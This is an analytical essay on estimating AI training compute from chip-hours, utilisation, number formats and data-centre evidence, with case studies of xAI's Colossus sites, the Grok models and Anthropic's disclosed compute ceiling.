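Meta published enough about its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, for anyone to calculate the utilisation of the whole run. The model card in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* gives 30.84 million hours of H100 time for the 405-billion-parameter version. The technical report gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so:

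30.84 million hours × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at peak speed

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1.1 × 10²⁶ ≈ 35%

The budget is a planned figure, but it is consistent with Meta's other numbers. Meta calculated that the best model for this budget would have 402 billion parameters and be trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training it would take 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within about 5% of the budget.

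The result of 35% is below the 38 to 43% that Meta reported, and interruptions probably explain most of the gap. Meta measured its percentages while training was running, whereas the chip-hours should also include time lost to failures and restarts. Meta says more than 90% of elapsed time went to useful training. If the chips ran at 41% of peak for 90% of the time, the overall figure would be 37%. The chip-hours may also include some later fine-tuning.

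An analyst who multiplies chips by calendar days needs the lower utilisation figure, which counts interruptions, because the days include them. Newer disclosures mostly give only the time lost. Google's Gemini 2.5 run, for example, was effective 93% of the time. If its chips reached 40% of peak during that time, overall utilisation was about 37%, but an analyst can't work out the chips' speed from the 93% alone.

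The Llama 3 figures also show how two mistakes can cancel out. The technical report describes failures over "a 54-day snapshot period", which a reader could easily take for the length of the run. Multiplying 54 days by the full cluster of about 24,600 GPUs gives 31.9 million GPU-hours, within 4% of the published 30.84 million. But Meta used at most two thirds of the cluster, so the run would have taken at least 78 days. An analyst who made both mistakes would get nearly the right total, and could then use the wrong cluster share or duration to estimate another run.

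### Reinforcement learning runs slower

The figures so far are for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks, which is the same kind of work as answering users. The model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory but does relatively little arithmetic with them, so it spends more of its time waiting for memory than it does in pretraining.

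Denain and Wu put utilisation in reinforcement learning at 5 to 20% in their main text, but at 1 to 10% in the appendix that describes the calculation. They don't explain the difference. The geometric mean is 10% for the first range and about 3% for the second, so the same number of operations would take about three times as much chip time at the second figure.

Suppose a developer spends half of a model's chip time on pretraining at 35% utilisation and half on reinforcement learning at 10%. Average utilisation is then 22.5%, and reinforcement learning accounts for only 22% of the operations. If reinforcement learning runs at 3% instead, the average falls to 19% and its share of the operations to 8%. An analyst who assumed 35% throughout would overstate the total operations by a factor of 1.6 if reinforcement learning ran at 10%, and 1.8 if it ran at 3%.

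This matters more as developers shift more training to reinforcement learning. A cluster can train one model for months and still perform far fewer operations than the pretraining figures would suggest.

### 8-bit capacity and 16-bit training

H100-equivalents measure 8-bit speed, and NVIDIA lists the H100's 16-bit peak as half of that. If an analyst multiplies a cluster's H100-equivalents by the 8-bit speed but the developer trained in 16-bit, the estimated compute will be twice the true figure.

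The utilisation rate has to match the number format too. Llama 3's 35% is a fraction of the 16-bit peak, and the same run achieved about 17% of the 8-bit peak. Applying the 35% to a newer run's 8-bit peak assumes that the run got the full speedup from 8-bit arithmetic. That is possible, but 8-bit arithmetic doesn't shorten the time a chip spends waiting for a slower chip or a failed server.

Developers seldom disclose the number format, so analysts usually have to assume one. Denain and Wu assumed 16-bit for MiniMax and Z.ai unless the developer stated otherwise, which left MiniMax-M2 as the only 8-bit model in their sample. Their assumption is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the other models used 16-bit.

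A single run can also mix number formats. Meta measured Llama 3's utilization against the 16-bit peak but added up its gradients in 32-bit to keep the training stable.

Compute totals can be hard to compare because Epoch AI's database counts an 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation as one FLOP each, even though the 16-bit one is more precise. If two models each took 10²⁶ FLOP, but one trained in 8-bit and the other in 16-bit, the 8-bit model could have needed only half as much hardware time.

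### How long a run lasts

*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives a training time of 90 to 100 days for GPT-4. A researcher at Epoch AI, commenting on the forum post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, wrote that recent large runs often take up to 90 days. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI gives a range of 90 to 165 days.

Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, based on 38 models. For a wider set of notable models going back to 2010, the factor was only 1.2.

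Training runs can't keep getting longer for much longer, for economic reasons. Each year, better training methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three, and the computing power that a dollar buys grows by about 1.35 times. The same result therefore costs about a quarter as much after a year, and just over a third as much after nine months. A developer that committed its chips to a very long run would risk losing to a competitor that started later. Epoch AI estimates that runs stop being worthwhile at about 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6 to 14 months. If run lengths keep growing at the rate Epoch AI projects, frontier runs would reach that limit around May 2027, though the date could fall anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029.

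Failures are frequent but add little to a run's length. Meta counted 466 interruptions to Llama 3 training in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours, and 419 of them were unexpected. Software handled all but three without significant manual intervention. If failures increase in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 similar GPUs would stop about every 27 minutes, so faster recovery becomes more important as clusters grow.

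The number of chips may also change during the run. Epoch AI believes that, with engineering effort, a developer can add newly delivered chips partway through. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, for example, grew from 300,000 H100e to 470,000 in late December 2025 and 690,000 in late March 2026. If a run there had lasted from the start of October to the end of March and used every new building as it opened, its average capacity would have been about 400,000 H100e. An estimate based on the first day's capacity would be a quarter too low, and one based on the last day's would be about 70% too high.

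### A worked example

Suppose an analyst has established that a developer trained a model on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. If all of them worked on the run for 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.30 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Here is how the answer changes with one assumption at a time, and then with all of them:

| Assumption changed | Training compute |
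|---|---|
| None | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Half of the chips worked on the run | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 15% utilisation | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% utilisation | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 60 days | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 165 days | 4.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Half of the chips, 15% utilisation, 60 days | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| All of the chips, 50% utilisation, 165 days, 8-bit | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 37, but the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the four assumptions are independent, and each range has about an 80% chance of containing the true value, the combined 80% range is roughly 9 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The top of that range is still more than six times the bottom, even though the analyst knows the cluster's size and chip type exactly. The range would be wider if the analyst had to infer the number of chips from cooling equipment.

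Most of the spread in estimates of a run's compute comes from utilisation and duration. A statement from the developer about either would narrow the estimate more than another satellite image of the site.

Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, probably from May to September 2024. A run of 90 to 165 days on that many chips would take between 86 million and 396 million GPU-hours, or between 9 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% of the 16-bit peak. Epoch AI based the cluster size on evidence about Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona. OpenAI has since said that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so the estimate could be too low if it left out chips elsewhere.

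### Sites have grown faster than some runs

The seven-month doubling that Epoch AI found in the record for computing capacity at a single site amounts to growth of 3.3 times a year since August 2024. These are some of the record holders:

| Date | Site | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 H100e |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100e |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 H100e |
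| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 H100e |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 H100e |
| July 2026 (projected that June) | Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 H100e |

The growth rate is uncertain because it rests on ten data points. When Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, the estimate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Epoch AI also doesn't expect any site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

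Training runs don't always grow at the same rate as the largest sites, and GPT-5 is the clearest example. OpenAI finished training GPT-4.5 around September 2024, when the largest site had about 100,000 H100e, and released GPT-5 in August 2025, when the largest had about 300,000. Scaling GPT-4.5's compute in proportion would give an estimate for GPT-5 about three times as high, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less. Earlier whole-numbered versions of GPT had each used around 100 times more training compute than the one before.

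Epoch AI attributes the drop to post-training, the stages after pretraining, which include reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. New techniques for training "reasoning" models then made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that they let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million.

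Those dollar amounts only illustrate how the saving works. A footnote in the same article suggests that GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than $500 million. The tenfold saving is an estimate based on limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 instead. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time, because the larger model would have needed many more experiments and much more high-quality training data while competitors were gaining ground. This is an inference about OpenAI's motives, but it fits the spending figures. OpenAI's R&D compute budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably used more total compute than GPT-4.5, counting experiments, even though its final run was smaller.

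The comparison also depends on what counts as training compute. If OpenAI used a larger model to write some of GPT-5's training data, someone could argue that part of the larger model's training compute belongs in GPT-5's total. Under the European Commission's rules, a developer would count the compute used to generate the data but could leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

In earlier years, the compute of the largest training runs grew faster than the speed of the leading AI supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, or 2.7 for company-owned machines, while the compute grew by a factor of four to five. Longer runs made up part of the difference. Training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, which together with the 2.7 for speed gives a growth in compute of about 3.8 times a year.

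A site's capacity can now far exceed what one model needs. Lee calculated from 16-bit speeds that Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month in December 2025. At 30% of its 16-bit peak, Colossus 2 could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. That is six times the top of the range for GPT-4.5 and about 25 times 10²⁶ operations, the level that Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models stayed under.

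An analyst also cannot assume that runs will stay small. Training xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, probably more than GPT-4.5. Final runs take such a small share of R&D compute that a developer could make one several times larger without buying any chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* similarly argues that even if delays in building data centers slow the growth of a company's total compute, its training runs could keep growing fivefold each year.

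## One site followed to the end: Colossus and the Grok models

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built two large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and trained its recent Grok models there. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026.

These sites are unusually well documented. Musk posts the number of GPUs, and the city's utility has published how much power it supplies. The Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned aerial photographs of the gas turbines, and SpaceX had to describe the hardware to investors. An analyst can therefore check most of the hardware figures against a second source.

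### The GPUs at Colossus 1

In spring 2024 xAI began converting a former Electrolux appliance factory. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its filing for investors, says the first 100,000 or so H100s came online in 122 days. According to Lockwood, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, and the GPUs were in four halls of 25,000 each.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives this timeline:

| Date | Computing capacity | IT power |
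|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2024 | 25,000 H100e | 35 MW |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 H100e | 139 MW |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 H100e | 278 MW |
| 22 July 2025 | 276,000 H100e | 340 MW |
| 17 September 2025 | 209,000 H100e | 268 MW |
| 7 November 2025 | 276,000 H100e | 340 MW |

The February and July figures rest mainly on statements by Musk and xAI. In February the site had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed. xAI reported that month that it was "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs". It's unclear whether that was one job or the total across several.

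TweakTown's *Elon Musk* quotes a July 2025 post in which Musk gave a total of 230,000 GPUs, "including 30k GB200s". If he was counting superchips, which have two GPUs each, the total would be 260,000. Epoch AI counted the 30,000 as single GPUs, and the press release xAI issued when it leased out the site in 2026 supports this. The release, reprinted in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAl’s First Memphis Data Center*, gave "over 220,000" GPUs, and a company advertising its hardware would be unlikely to leave out 40,000 of them.

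Epoch AI's estimate drops by about a quarter in September 2025 because satellite images showed that xAI had removed some of the air-cooled chillers, and a new substation didn't appear to be connected to the building yet. The estimate stays lower until November, when Epoch AI expected the substation to be supplying power. An analyst who relied on Musk's July post would have missed the drop.

### Checking the GPU counts against the power supply

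For the H100s at Colossus, Epoch AI multiplies each GPU's 700 watts by 2.03 for the other computing equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and power losses:

700 watts × 2.03 × 1.2 ≈ 1,705 watts of facility power per GPU at peak

SpaceX's own figure supports the first factor. The company reports about 130 MW of "compute power" for the first 100,000 H100s, or 1,300 watts each. Adding Epoch AI's usual 14% for storage and networking between racks brings that to about 1,480 watts, within 5% of 700 × 2.03. At 1,705 watts per GPU, the site would need about 171 MW for 100,000 GPUs and 341 MW for 200,000.

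The grid couldn't supply that in 2024. Lockwood reports that the site had only 8 MW of power in July 2024 and that xAI was using portable gas generators in September. Lockwood identifies one as a 16 MW machine. Eleven of those would have made up the difference, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines that year. The site could therefore have powered Musk's first 100,000 GPUs, but only with the turbines running.

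The evidence for 200,000 GPUs in February 2025 is weaker. A satellite image from 6 March shows a second substation still "almost connected", so nearly all the power in February must have come from turbines. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, SemiAnalysis, 2025) puts the turbines at Colossus 1 at about 240 MW. Together with 8 MW from the grid, that is enough for about 145,000 H100s at peak power, or 194,000 if they draw three quarters of their peak on average. But the 240 MW figure dates from September, after xAI had started removing turbines, so there may have been more power in February. xAI may have installed 200,000 GPUs by then but been unable to run them all at full speed.

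The site clearly had enough power by May, when the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, said that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150 MW, which the utility expected to deliver in the autumn. Together with 240 MW of turbines, the 150 MW already being supplied would have given the site about 390 MW.

The Federation of American Scientists shows how much of this an analyst could have worked out from images. In July 2024 the utility had published an annotated satellite photograph that labelled one substation as 8 MW and the site of a future one as 150 MW. A third substation, visible in October 2025, was about the same size as the second, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. That matched the extra power xAI had requested. The method is approximate, because the second substation was supplying 142 MW rather than 150 MW.

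Turbine counts are harder to use because they changed often. Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines by April 2025. xAI began dismantling some after public complaints, received approval for 15 permanent ones in July, and had 12 in place in October. By 2026, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, the site had about 198 MW of its own generation and 300 MW from the grid, more than the roughly 410 MW that its 340 MW of IT equipment would need at peak.

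The cooling equipment is weaker evidence here. The Federation reports that Epoch AI's estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. If that is IT power, it would be enough for 138,000 to 344,000 H100s. Musk's counts for February and July both fall within that range, but it is too wide to confirm either.

### Counting chillers at Colossus 2

xAI bought a warehouse for Colossus 2 in March 2025. Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 air-cooled chillers there on 22 August, which they read as roughly 200 MW of cooling, enough for about 110,000 GB200 GPUs.

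About eight months later, SpaceX told investors that the first cluster at Colossus 2 had roughly 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of compute power. The disclosure is one of the best public tests of an outside estimate, because the analysts had already published theirs.

The agreement on the number of GPUs is partly luck, though. Dividing 200 MW by 110,000 gives 1,818 watts per GPU, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure for a GPU and its share of the server. That leaves nothing for storage, switches between racks or the other heat that chillers have to remove. Epoch AI allows 2,090 watts per GPU once this other computing equipment is included, and at that rate 200 MW would support only 96,000 GPUs.

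Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes SpaceX's 210 MW to be the power of the GPU servers alone and estimates 239 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's researchers had counted 121 chillers on 8 September and also estimated about 200 MW from them. Either xAI added more cooling before the cluster opened, or the chillers could remove more heat than the researchers thought. The error is still well within Epoch AI's usual margin, a factor of 1.4.

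The chillers also couldn't have shown which GPUs were inside, but Musk had already said that Colossus 2 would use GB200s and GB300s. If Ontiveros and colleagues had assumed H100s, they would have estimated about 157,000 H100e from the same 200 MW, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 278,000 H100e for the actual cluster.

Musk's statements about Colossus 2 were much less accurate than those about Colossus 1. In July 2025 he posted that the first batch of 550,000 GPUs would start going online "in a few weeks". Epoch AI dates the first 110,000 to 19 October. By mid-June 2026, eleven months after his post, the site had about 440,000.

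In January 2026 Musk claimed that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI found only about 350 MW of cooling in satellite images and expected the site to reach 1 GW in May. Epoch AI later estimated that the site had 490 MW of IT power in April and 946 MW in mid-June, so Musk's claim was about five months early.

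SpaceX's filing also mentions a gigawatt, but for Colossus 1 and 2 together. By the measure behind the 210 MW figure, Colossus 1 has about 310 MW and the first two clusters at Colossus 2 have 210 and 220 MW, for a total of 740 MW. To reach a gigawatt, SpaceX may have included part of the next expansion or counted cooling.

### What xAI said about Grok 3

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, the month in which Colossus 1 reached 200,000 GPUs. It would be easy to conclude that Grok 3 was trained on all of them, but the dates don't allow it. xAI finished pretraining in early January, and the first 100,000 GPUs were the only ones that had been available since September. Some of the second 100,000 may have helped with later stages of training.

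xAI described Grok 3's training mainly by comparing it with Grok 2. Musk posted in September 2024 that Grok 3 was training with ten times the compute of Grok 2, "soon 20X". At the launch a member of the team said ten times and Musk said 15. These are ratios to a number that xAI hadn't published, and the first may refer to compute while the second refers to the number of GPUs.

The cluster gives a rough ceiling for pretraining. Suppose all 100,000 H100s worked on Grok 3 from 2 September to 1 January, which is 121 days, at the 35% utilisation that Meta's figures imply for Llama 3:

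100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.35 × 121 × 86,400 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The result would double if xAI trained in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation. Mistakenly using 200,000 GPUs in the calculation would also double it.

Epoch AI lists Grok 3 as the first model in its dataset above 10²⁶ FLOP, which is consistent with this ceiling. That figure also bears on whether the four halls could work together, since Lockwood mentions rumours that they weren't designed to run as a single system. In 16-bit arithmetic, one hall of 25,000 GPUs could have done only about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in those 121 days, so xAI would have needed more than one hall to pass 10²⁶. In 8-bit, one hall could have been enough.

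### Checking the estimate for Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which made it the largest known training run. It didn't get these numbers from the site's capacity. It started from what was known about Grok 3's training and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up for Grok 4. It warns that xAI's statements are often vague and that both numbers are very uncertain.

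The cluster can therefore serve as a check. Could Colossus 1 have supplied 246 million H100-hours in time?

| GPUs used for the run | Duration | Average facility power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 103 days | 126 MW |
| 150,000 | 68 days | 189 MW |
| 200,000 | 51 days | 252 MW |

The release came 142 days after 17 February, so the run would fit in all three cases. The 100,000-GPU case matches Epoch AI's separate estimate of the cluster that trained Grok 4 and would leave 39 days for testing and delays.

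In those 142 days, 200,000 GPUs could have supplied 682 million H100-hours, and Grok 4 would have needed 36% of them. The rest could have gone to experiments, other models or idle time. Inference probably did not use them, since Musk wrote in his July post that Colossus 1 was for training and that cloud providers handled inference.

The calculation changes if xAI built Grok 4 on the model it had already pretrained for Grok 3. At the launch, xAI showed equal pretraining compute for the two models, which is consistent with this. xAI would then have used some of the 246 million hours in autumn 2024, on the first 100,000 GPUs, and the work in 2025 would have taken less time than the table shows.

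#### Energy

Epoch AI's energy estimate for Grok 4 is 310 GWh:

246 million hours × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 GWh

The last factor accounts for chips typically drawing about three quarters of their peak power during training. Over 51 days, 310 GWh is an average of 252 MW. The site had 278 MW of IT power at the time, or about 334 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2, so the run would have used 75% of the site's capacity, which is normal for a data center.

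But this agreement doesn't show whether the figure of 246 million hours is correct. The formula assigns every GPU an average of about 1,280 watts, so 200,000 GPUs will always draw about 256 MW, however long they run. If the true figure were 500 million hours, the energy and the duration would both roughly double and the average power would stay the same. The check only tests the assumptions about power per GPU and the size of the site. To test the hours, we'd need a record of the electricity or gas the site actually used.

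Epoch AI's cost estimate of $490 million has the same weakness, since both of its methods start from the 246 million hours.

If the run used all 200,000 GPUs, its average power of 252 MW means it needed the turbines, since the grid was supplying only 150 MW in May. Epoch AI writes that the site ran mainly on gas turbines while xAI trained Grok 4, but if the grid supplied its full 150 MW throughout, the turbines would have provided only about 40% of the power. The turbines' share affects the emissions estimate but not the compute estimate.

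#### Utilisation

Dividing the operations by the chip time gives the average speed of each GPU:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (246 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

That is 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak, or 29% of its 8-bit peak.

A utilization of 57% is implausibly high. Meta reported 43% at best for its largest Llama 3 model, and its whole training run averaged about 35%. Any time Grok 4 spent on reinforcement learning would lower its average further. If xAI trained in 16-bit arithmetic, either the number of hours is too low or the number of operations is too high.

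29% of the 8-bit peak is plausible. It is just below Epoch AI's typical range of 30 to 50%, as expected if xAI used a lot of reinforcement learning. Here is what 246 million H100-hours would produce under different assumptions:

| Number format | 35% utilisation throughout | Half the time at 35%, half on reinforcement learning at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit | 6.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |

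So 5 × 10²⁶ is a reasonable estimate if xAI trained mostly in 8-bit arithmetic. Otherwise, it is too high by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2.5. xAI more likely did use mostly 8-bit arithmetic, since most frontier runs probably do now, but evidence about the site can't confirm this.

Epoch AI may also have calculated one of the two numbers from the other by assuming a utilisation rate. In that case the 29% would be that assumed rate, and finding it plausible would confirm very little.

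### A new tenant in 2026

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and some capacity at Colossus 2. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) put the Colossus 1 share at more than 300 MW. Epoch AI assumes Anthropic was using it by 1 June.

None of this was visible in overhead images. Epoch AI compared an image from 15 June with one from February and found no major changes apart from some solar panels next to the building. The site had the same GPUs, cooling towers and substations, but the GPUs were now running Claude instead of Grok. An analyst who knew the site only from images would have kept counting its 276,000 H100e towards xAI's next model.

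In a post explaining the decision, Musk said that his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2. In another post, he reserved the right to take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, so the tenant could change again. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes both posts.

The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* gives a less flattering account, based on reporting by Bloomberg. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced Grok models on three campuses working together. It ran into delays connecting Colossus 1 to the other two, which were more than 10 miles away, and the older network equipment and mix of chips made the delays worse. Distance alone is unlikely to have been the problem, since Google has trained models across several data centers. An analyst who added up neighbouring sites could have mistaken the combined capacity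 of Colossus 1 and 2, about 1.4 million H100e in June 2026, for the size of one cluster.

The Miami Herald (2026) carried a report that an internal memo in April put the utilisation of xAI's chips at only 11%. If that means 11% of peak speed, an analyst who assumed 30 to 50% for xAI's whole fleet would have overestimated its compute by a factor of about three to five. The memo dates from nine months after Grok 4's release, so it isn't evidence about that run.

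Colossus 2 has also become harder to interpret. SpaceX told investors that it was training Grok 5 there, but *Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models* (alby13, 2026) relays an April announcement by Musk that the site was training seven models at once, ranging from an image and video model to a Grok model with 10 trillion parameters. Epoch AI estimated that the site had 556,000 H100e that month, or about 79,000 per model if xAI had divided it equally. If xAI had instead divided it among the six language models in proportion to their parameters, the largest would have had about 265,000 H100e.

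Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. The site had about 1.11 million H100e in mid-June. Anthropic's share was probably around 240,000, which leaves about 870,000 for Cursor and all of SpaceXAI's own work. If the 110,000 GPUs that Google agreed to rent from SpaceX from October are at the same site, the remainder falls to about 590,000 H100e. Anthropic was also due to receive more capacity by December, so the hardware available for Grok 5 may have shrunk while the site was growing.

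## How the estimates compare with what developers have disclosed

Later disclosures have mostly supported outside estimates of hardware. At Colossus 2, for example, SpaceX's GPU count matched the one SemiAnalysis had estimated from the site's chillers. Estimates of a run's compute are much harder to check because developers rarely publish that figure, but two disclosures help. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed an upper limit on the compute used for most of its 2026 models, and two years earlier the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the chips and hours used to train a single model. Both companies had far more hardware than these runs needed.

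### What Anthropic disclosed

In a 4 December post on measuring capabilities, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic's frontier models for the most part used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and that "in many cases they used considerably less", according to backslashN. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same claim about most of the Claude models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". He added that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart) reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

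McCandlish also clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training. Without that clarification, the totals would have been consistent with a model using 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and any amount afterwards.

Anthropic didn't disclose the total compute for any single model, which models were below the threshold, what chips or number format it used, or how long the runs took. "Most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, used less.

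It is also unclear how Anthropic counted models that build on other models. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If Anthropic left out the compute used to train Mythos 5, as the European Commission's convention allows, a Claude model could count as under 10²⁶ FLOP while depending on a run well over that.

Several releases may also share one pretraining run. Kaplan published each model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text after the first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all have a loss of about 0.279, as we would expect if Anthropic pretrained one model and improved it twice with further post-training. In that case, an analyst who counted back four months from the release of 3.7 Sonnet would look at the wrong hardware, because the pretraining cluster must have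 been running before June 2024.

Anthropic's claim that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs is probably accurate, though its vagueness limits how outsiders can use it. The company had reason to want to look efficient because it had filed its prospectus in October, but McCandlish used the disclosure to argue for a stricter legal threshold that would cover more of Anthropic's own models. He also accepted that publishing the figure would put the company at some competitive disadvantage, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

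### Nesov's estimate for Claude Opus 4.x

There are few outside estimates to compare with Anthropic's statement, since Costa found none for any closed 2026 system in his sample. Nesov had published one for the Opus 4 series, guessing that Anthropic initially trained it with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, on compute equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

His hardware and operations figures fit together if the run lasted about three months at 40% utilisation, which he often assumes:

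50,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

After Anthropic's statement he cut the hardware to about 25,000 H100s' worth. He changed three assumptions.

Nesov had assumed training in 8-bit number formats because he took the design of Nvidia's newest chips, Rubin, as a sign of how the biggest developers train. Nvidia designed Rubin to be 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, compared with twice as fast for older chips. He now guesses that Anthropic trained Opus 4.x in 16-bit.

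Nesov assumes that Opus is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and that these active parameters are an eighth of the total. For any compute budget, some ratio of training tokens to active parameters gives the best model. Nesov lowered his guess for this ratio from 120 to 60.

Nesov checks a model's size against what Anthropic charges for it. A larger model costs more to run, so its price indicates its size, given an assumed profit margin and the chips' efficiency when serving users. He had assumed that the chips run at 60 to 70% of their peak, and now guesses about 40%.

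The ratio of tokens to parameters links a model's size to its training compute. At six operations per active parameter per token, compute is 6 × ratio × (active parameters)². With the old and new assumptions:

6 × 120 × (650 × 10⁹)² ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

6 × 60 × (450 × 10⁹)² ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Nesov's estimate of the operations fell by a factor of four, but his estimate of the hardware only halved, because the 16-bit format is slower. If his new estimate is right, his original one overstated the size of the cluster by a factor of two.

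Other combinations fit Anthropic's statement just as well. This table assumes 90 days at 40% utilisation throughout:

| | Format | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Training compute | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's original guess | 8-bit | 120 | 650 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 49,000 |
| Nesov's revised guess | 16-bit | 60 | 450 billion | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | 24,000 |
| Smaller model, old ratio | 16-bit | 120 | 325 billion | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | 25,000 |
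| Smaller model, old ratio, 8-bit | 8-bit | 120 | 325 billion | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | 12,000 |

The model's price doesn't show which row is right. The cost of answering a user depends roughly on the number of active parameters divided by the efficiency of the chips. For the original guess, this is 650 ÷ 0.65 = 1,000. A model with 450 billion active parameters on chips at 40% efficiency gives 1,125, and one with 325 billion at 30% gives 1,083. These are too close to tell apart by price, because people outside Anthropic know so little about its profit margin on each model. Nesov considered the 325-billion case but chose the 450-billion one. He could not have kept the old ratio of 120 with 450 billion parameters, because that model would have needed 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

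The disclosure also doesn't prove the original guess wrong, because Anthropic didn't name Opus 4.x, which could be one of the exceptions. If it isn't, the true figure is below 10²⁶ and Nesov's first figure was at least three times too high.

### Eight days in Indiana

The ceiling looks very low beside Anthropic's hardware. At the end of 2025, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, where Anthropic is the main user, had about 470,000 H100e. Suppose all of it worked on one run in 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation:

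470,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.30 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

10²⁶ ÷ (1.4 × 10²⁰) ≈ 717,000 seconds, or 8.3 days

Reinforcement learning would lengthen this to 11 days at the 22.5% average utilisation worked out earlier, or about 13 days at 19%. With the campus's current 818,000 H100e, training at 30% utilisation would take under five days.

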